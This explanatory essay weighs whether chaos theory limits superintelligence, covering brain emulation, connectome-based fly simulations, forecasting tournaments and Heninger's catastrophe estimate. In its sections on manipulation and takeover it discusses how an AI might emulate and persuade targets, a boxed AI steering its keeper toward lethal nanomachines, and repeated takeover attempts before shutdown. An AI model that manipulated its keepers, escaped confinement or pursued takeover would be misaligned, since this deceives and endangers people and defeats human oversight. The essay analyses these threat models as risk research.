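Heninger and Johnson do not clearly separate three claims: that nobody can predict one person's exact future, that a working emulation is impossible, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do, is therefore harder to build. The evidence strongly supports the claim about exact prediction, at least for the detailed electrical activity of a brain. The evidence is weaker for behaviour. Heninger and Johnson accept that much behaviour is predictable, because some parts of the brain do not behave chaotically and some chaos has stable statistics.

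Whether emulation is possible depends on what an emulation has to do. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) requires it to produce the brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of detail. It need not match the original moment by moment. No brain could match even itself that closely, since two runs from the same state would soon diverge, as they did in Nolte and colleagues' simulation. An emulated person who chose tea where the original chose coffee could still have the same memories, skills and temperament.

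Heninger and Johnson anticipate this reply. They accept that one might sample human-like behaviour from a probability distribution, but answer that the distribution could be too large to work out and might itself change chaotically. This is a serious problem for someone who extrapolates from a record of a person's past behaviour, but less serious for an emulation, which would run the process that generates the behaviour. If that process has the right rules, its statistics will drift as the person's would, though not along the same path. Their answer does apply to emulation if the rules depend on detail that the emulation leaves out.

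How much detail that is matters enormously for cost. AI Impacts lists estimates of the computing power needed to model a brain, most of them from a survey by the funder Open Philanthropy:

| What the model includes | Arithmetic operations per second |
|---|---|
| Spikes passing through synapses | 10¹² to 10¹⁷ |
| Some of the more complex behaviour inside each neuron | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ |
| Proteins and other fine structures | About 10²¹ |
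| The random motion of molecules | 10⁴³ |

Chaos would force an emulator to follow every molecule, a hopeless task, only if the molecules' exact motion mattered and not just its statistics. Instead of tracking molecules, Nolte and colleagues gave every synapse two random number generators, one to decide whether an arriving spike got through and one to trigger occasional spontaneous releases.

Heninger and Johnson reason that evolution would have removed chaos from the brain if it were useless. If some human abilities need chaos to amplify quantum effects, an ordinary computer might be unable to reproduce them. Critics reply that a random number generator could again replace any useful chaos, which weakens the claim about AGI. People can reliably do improbable things, such as travel to the Moon. Unpredictable amplification of atomic noise can't explain that reliability, so the brain must have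 systematic ways of learning about the world, and programmers could write software that works on the same principles.

That reply is slightly too strong, because the rabbit's olfactory bulb may use chaos for something other than randomness. AI Impacts suggests that it stores learned smells as rhythms within the chaotic motion and can switch to them quickly. But a computer can simulate chaotic equations too, and the mechanism doesn't depend on the exact position of any atom. Emulation is also only one route to AGI. If it turned out to be impossible, people who believed in AGI mainly because brains can be copied should become less confident, as Heninger and Johnson say, but engineers who build AI without copying a brain wouldn't be affected.

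Heninger's *Whole Bird Emulation requires Quantum Mechanics* (2023), a blog post that he labels "written for engagement", argues similarly from birds' magnetic sense. Light striking a pigment in a bird's eye creates a pair of electrons whose spins respond to the Earth's magnetic field, so emulating how the bird navigates would require a quantum calculation. Heninger concedes that the calculation is simple. Someone could do it once, record how the pigment's chemical products vary with the field, and model the rest of the bird without quantum mechanics, which makes the magnetic sense a good example of coarse-graining. He adds that quantum effects in one part of a bird make them more likely in other parts, which is reasonable but weak evidence about human brains.

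### Worms and flies

In 2023 Heninger and Johnson also pointed to a practical failure. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have known its wiring since 1986, but nobody had made a simulation that behaved like the worm. They cited *Whole Brain Emulation*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong that reported no progress in ten years. They blamed this partly on a lack of funding.

Zanichelli and colleagues report that worm models with simulated bodies now reproduce specific behaviours. But nobody had simultaneously recorded every spike from even 90% of any animal's neurons. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names the shortage of experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Slow progress in emulating the worm is therefore poor evidence that chaos is the obstacle.

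Fly research has moved faster. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) started with a map of which neurons connect to which (a connectome) in the brain and nerve cord of one adult fly. They turned this map into a network of 172,433 simple spiking neurons, which they did not train, and connected it to a simulated body. One fixed rule converted smells and approaching objects into activity in the sensory neurons, and another converted activity in the leg neurons into steps.

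Twenty simulated flies, each with its own starting conditions and input, searched nine arenas containing 32 odour sources and reached 95% of the sources on average. This fell to 18% when Minnick and colleagues shuffled the wiring but kept each neuron's number of connections, and to 2% when they replayed the successful flies' leg commands with the senses switched off. The flies succeeded because they kept correcting their course, so the simulation could show the right behaviour without reproducing any one fly's path.

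It is still far from a complete emulation. Outside the body, only 7 of 15 known pathways passed every test. One escape signal failed to reach its muscle neuron until the researchers added an electrical connection that the wiring diagram lacked. A smell activated 68% of the cells in one memory centre, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly, until they weakened one class of synapse. A few weeks earlier, after a wave of online demonstrations, Mineault (2026) wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". He pointed out that a connectome gives the number of synapses between neurons but not their exact strength or delay. Better measurements could fill these gaps. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that scientists think human brain emulation will happen, probably in a few decades.

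### Manipulation without a simulation

Some people expect a superintelligence to become arbitrarily good at persuasion. It might emulate its target, test many messages on the emulation and send the one that worked best. Heninger and Johnson answer that this would fail if emulation is impossible. They expect heuristics to work best, such as the rules of thumb people learn by imagining themselves in someone else's place, just as averages eventually predict the weather better than a detailed forecast does. They suspect that the limit on this kind of skill is fairly low. They propose checking this against the most effective brainwashing humans have managed, but had not done so when they wrote.

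Critics answer that people manipulate one another all the time without simulating anyone. Con artists don't need to know what their victims will say next, because they can hear each reply and adjust, like a pinball player who can push the ball after every bounce. AI Impacts argues that completely controlling a brain would take more than one input a second, including microscopic inputs inside the skull. That may well be true, but someone who wants a password doesn't need complete control. They need only one outcome, and many different trains of thought can lead to it.

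An emulation could be useful even if it soon diverged from its target. A manipulator could run it a thousand times with different random numbers and count how often each message succeeded, much as weather centres run groups of forecasts. Chaos would prevent this only if those frequencies changed too quickly to be useful, and Heninger and Johnson say they make no strong claim about whether they do.

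"AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos" also argues that chaos makes adversarial attacks on people less likely. An adversarial image contains small changes chosen to make a recognition program mislabel it. A similar attack on people would only have to make one misreading more common, not determine anyone's exact response. The experiments on touch suggest that chaos gives perception little protection, because the cortex responds most reliably to input from the senses. Vision may differ from touch, and making someone misread a picture would not necessarily change what they decide.

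Heninger and Johnson add that a threat to torture simulated copies of someone works only if the copies are good enough to make that person unsure whether they are the original. They also argue that acausal trade can involve only behaviour that chaos does not determine, because in such trade agents who cannot communicate cooperate by predicting each other.

Experiments can measure persuasion directly, by randomly assigning some people to talk with an AI and then comparing their opinions with a control group's. The result is an average, which is weak evidence of how well the AI could control one individual. Suppose the AI moved opinion by 5 points on a 100-point scale. Everyone might have moved by 5 points, or one person in ten by 50 and the rest not at all. Researchers can't easily distinguish these cases, because they never observe the same person both with and without the conversation. A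 few people could therefore be very easy to influence even if the average effect is small, and a large average effect would not show that the AI could make a particular person do a particular thing.

An AI's chance of manipulating someone depends on how many people it can target. If a message has a 1% chance of working on each person, independently, sending it to 300 people gives a 95% chance that at least one will comply. An AI confined to a box that can send only one message to one keeper has a 1% chance. If it can keep talking, its chances depend on how much it learns from each reply, and we can't derive a figure for that from chaos theory.

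## Human societies: forecasting, planning and the chance of a takeover

In the story that opens the 2023 page, a boxed AI makes a remark that changes its keeper's tone of voice in a later conversation, which eventually leads to lethal nanomachines. This plan needs exact long-range prediction because a change of tone doesn't favour nanomachines over any other outcome. To choose the right remark, the AI would have to foresee what the other person in that conversation will do differently, whom that will affect, and so on for months or years. From inside the box, it can't correct anything that goes wrong. Suppose the plan has 30 steps and the AI is 90% sure of each one. The plan then works about 4% of the time. A cleverer AI could raise the 90%, but not at a step that depends on chaos. If one step depends on which of ten strangers someone sits next to on a train, and nobody can foresee that,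 the plan has about a 10% chance at best, however well the AI predicts the other steps.

The objection to the story is sound but doesn't settle much, because Heninger and Johnson never found the story in writing and grant that few people's worries depend on it. In a more plausible takeover plan, the AI would take many steps, watching the results and adjusting. Whether chaos limits such a plan depends on how predictable societies are.

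### Traffic and markets

The series offers little on human societies. In *Chaos in Humans*, AI Impacts admits it has little expertise on them and mostly tries to show that some chaos exists above the level of the individual. Its clearest example is traffic, which engineers can model as a fluid. Stop-and-go waves form on motorways between junctions, and the rate of flow can also vary chaotically. Traffic engineers try to design roads to prevent this, so traffic is also an example of people removing chaos.

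Some researchers have reported chaos in financial markets, but AI Impacts is sceptical and thinks markets are better described as anti-inductive. In an anti-inductive system, a pattern disappears once people find it, because they trade on it until it is no longer profitable. This limit differs from chaos in the weather because forecasting a market price can change it. The first trader to notice a pattern still profits from it, so a superintelligence that was always first could do very well in a market that looked random to everyone else.

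Chaos is hard to prove in any system with many variables. One way to detect it in a historical record is to find two moments when the system was in almost the same state and see how quickly the two courses diverged afterwards. Suppose "almost the same" means that every variable falls in the same tenth of its range, and that the variables move independently. A given state then recurs about once in 1,000 observations if there are three variables, and once in 10²⁰ if there are twenty. A century of daily records has about 36,500 observations. Real variables tend to move together, which makes near-repeats more common, but a society's rules also change over a century. Outside shocks make chaos even harder to identify. AI Impacts mentions the same difficulty with food webs, where swings in animal numbers may come from chaos among the species or from chaos in their environment.

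In their introductory blog post, Heninger and Johnson write that if we can prove a system is chaotic, we can conclude that it offers diminishing returns to intelligence. They don't prove that whole societies are chaotic, and they don't give a Lyapunov time for societies, which the formula for the prediction horizon requires. The claim that social forecasting has a limit therefore needs other evidence or arguments.

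### Do leaders need less intelligence than engineers?

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, accept that AI will surpass people in many fields, including hacking and parts of science, but doubt that this would put it in charge. Their main reason is that uncertainty grows with the time horizon. Beyond some point, a sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb, so extra intelligence helps mainly over medium time horizons.

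They separate short-term goals, such as designing a bridge, from long-term ones, such as running a company for a decade. People can check a bridge design before building it, but they can't confidently judge a ten-year strategy until the company has tried it. They expect most of AI's power to come from systems with short-term goals, which people could use too. The main contest would then be between an AI with long-term goals and people assisted by short-term AI. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI, and doubt that the second would have much of an advantage.

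Their evidence is a set of average scores from Swedish army entrance tests:

| Occupation | Standard deviations above average |
|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 1.2 |
| Economists | 1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 0.9 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 |
| Mayors | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 |

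Barak and Edelman point out that the leaders score lower than the professionals, though many of the leaders earn more. They argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

The data are weaker than that suggests. Doctors average only 1.2 standard deviations, so by the same test intelligence wouldn't be the key to medicine either. Among chief executives, scores rise with the size of the firm, even though Barak and Edelman count decisions that involve more people as longer-horizon ones. The heads of the largest firms score almost as high as lawyers. Differences within the human range are also weak evidence about a mind far outside it.

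Heninger and Johnson think the argument has some merit but needs correcting. A time horizon means little by itself, because a year is a long time for the weather but a very short one for the Earth's mantle. More importantly, chaos reduces the marginal benefit of more intelligence, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the skill needed for the best possible performance, since good rules of thumb are also hard to work out. If chief executives also need charisma, and firms have to trade it off against intelligence, that alone would explain the Swedish scores.

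"AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos" (2023) also rejects the conclusion that people with narrow AI could compete successfully with a superintelligence. People are bad at many things that don't seem inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos. The page takes the argument to show that the difference in skill may be smaller than one might expect, not that it is close to zero. This seems right, but it makes the page's claim about takeover much weaker than its title might suggest.

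A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay objected that even if elaborate long-term strategies usually fail, an AI needs to find only one that works.

### What a stronger claim would have to show

Some people think chaos would prevent a superintelligence from outmanoeuvring humanity. The objection that this reasoning would also rule out human successes is especially strong for societies, because people have founded companies and won wars despite the same unpredictability. To answer it, defenders of the view have to show that little predictable structure remains for a superintelligence to find.

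According to the LessWrong post *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence*, the argument would have to leave room for the large advances that people are still likely to make and rule out every way of avoiding or altering the chaotic systems in the AI's path. Nobody has met either requirement. Without such an argument, one can only guess how much structure remains, and there is no obvious reason to be confident that little does.

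A takeover is also a contest, so an AI needs to do better than its human opponents, not as well as physics allows. A small advantage can be enough if it applies often. Someone who wins 52% of independent contests has about an 89% chance of coming out ahead over 1,000 of them, even without knowing how the next one will go. Casinos make money this way. But if people would shut an AI down after its first failed attempt, it gets only one contest, and a 2-point edge helps very little. An AI that can steer events as they unfold also has less need for long forecasts, as in the pinball example.

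### Forecasting tournaments

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor claim that forecasts of public events have a high "irreducible error", which no forecaster can remove, and that people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They are unsure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration, which means giving probabilities that don't match how often things happen.

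*FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) describes the most careful comparison of bots with a live human team, run by the forecasting platform Metaculus. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 questions that resolved between January and May 2026, on subjects such as Tesla's deliveries, petrol prices and whether OpenAI would file to go public. They had three days for each question and could discuss it. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on a separate set of questions and combined their forecasts.

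On a question where the answer turns out to be yes, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

so zero is a tie and a negative score means that the professionals did better. A score of −20 is what the bots would get by giving 57% to something that happened when the professionals gave it 70%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, gives the whole series:

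| Season | Bot team's average score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Neither team was detectably better in the summer. The p-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way, so either team could actually be several points better. In the individual rankings, human professionals still took the top four places, but they held only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

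In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from a second test, ForecastBench. It found several AI systems statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. On questions taken from prediction markets, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median for the first time. The human comparison is weaker in this test, because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the institute had to extrapolate from them.

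*Not So Fast* (2026) is a rebuttal by Good Judgment, which has an interest in the answer because it provides superforecasters' predictions to clients. The rebuttal fairly objects that in ForecastBench the superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams do better, and that AI systems may simply copy the market prices they see. An earlier model's forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994. Good Judgment also cites Metaculus's professionals as winning "by a large margin", which was true in mid-2025 but not in either 2026 tournament.

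De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August 2026 a bot was in first place in the Metaculus Cup, another forecasting tournament, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. He works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore survived so far, at least against teams, but that doesn't mean there is a ceiling where they put it. AI scores should level off at the human level if people are close to the limit, and rise past it if people are well short. The two cases look identical while the gap between AI and people is about zero, as it is now. The change between spring and summer was too small to show whether the bots are still improving, so only later tournaments can show whether the gap stays there.

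Market prices don't show where the ceiling is either, because prediction markets are anti-inductive too. Anyone who can beat the price has a reason to trade until it is right, so good forecasters raise the standard they have to beat. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) looked at 527 ForecastBench forecasters and found none who demonstrably beat the market price they had been given. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Failing to beat the market shows that a forecaster knows no more than the traders do, but it doesn't show that nothing more can be known.

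The tournaments also leave out much of what a planner needs. The spring questions all resolved within five months, whereas Barak and Edelman's argument is about years. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. These forecasts estimate how one event would change the chance of another. A planner needs them to compare what would happen after each possible action. They are also hard to score, since only one of the actions takes place.

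### Heninger's own estimate

Heninger gives his wider views in *My Current Thoughts on the AI Strategic Landscape*, which he wrote slightly less than a year after joining AI Impacts. His gut feeling is that the chance of AI causing a catastrophe is "Maybe 3%". Chaos contributes to this low figure mainly through his views about the brain. He thinks whole brain emulation is impossible on an ordinary computer, and that artificial general intelligence is extraordinarily difficult or impossible. He doesn't list the unpredictability of societies among his reasons. The threats he takes most seriously include an AI hacking nuclear arsenals or engineering viruses, and neither requires predicting how a society will develop years ahead.

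Some of his other reasons now look weaker. He expected AI to take a long time to go from the bottom to the top of the human range on any particular skill, since it had taken decades in past cases. In forecasting, bots went from clearly losing to professionals to tying with them in about a year, though that covers only the top of the human range.

Heninger still supports slowing AI development. A 1% chance of killing everyone amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and his own estimate of 3% amounts to about 240 million. He doesn't think expected deaths are the best measure, because humanity could recover from losing 1% of its people but not from extinction. He compares AI with nuclear weapons and climate change, each of which the philosopher Toby Ord gives about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He wants strict regulation, cautious development and serious consideration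 of outright bans. His scepticism about AI's powers also supports slowing down. If general intelligence is as hard to build as he believes, the enormous benefits some people expect from it are also unlikely, so slowing down would give up less.
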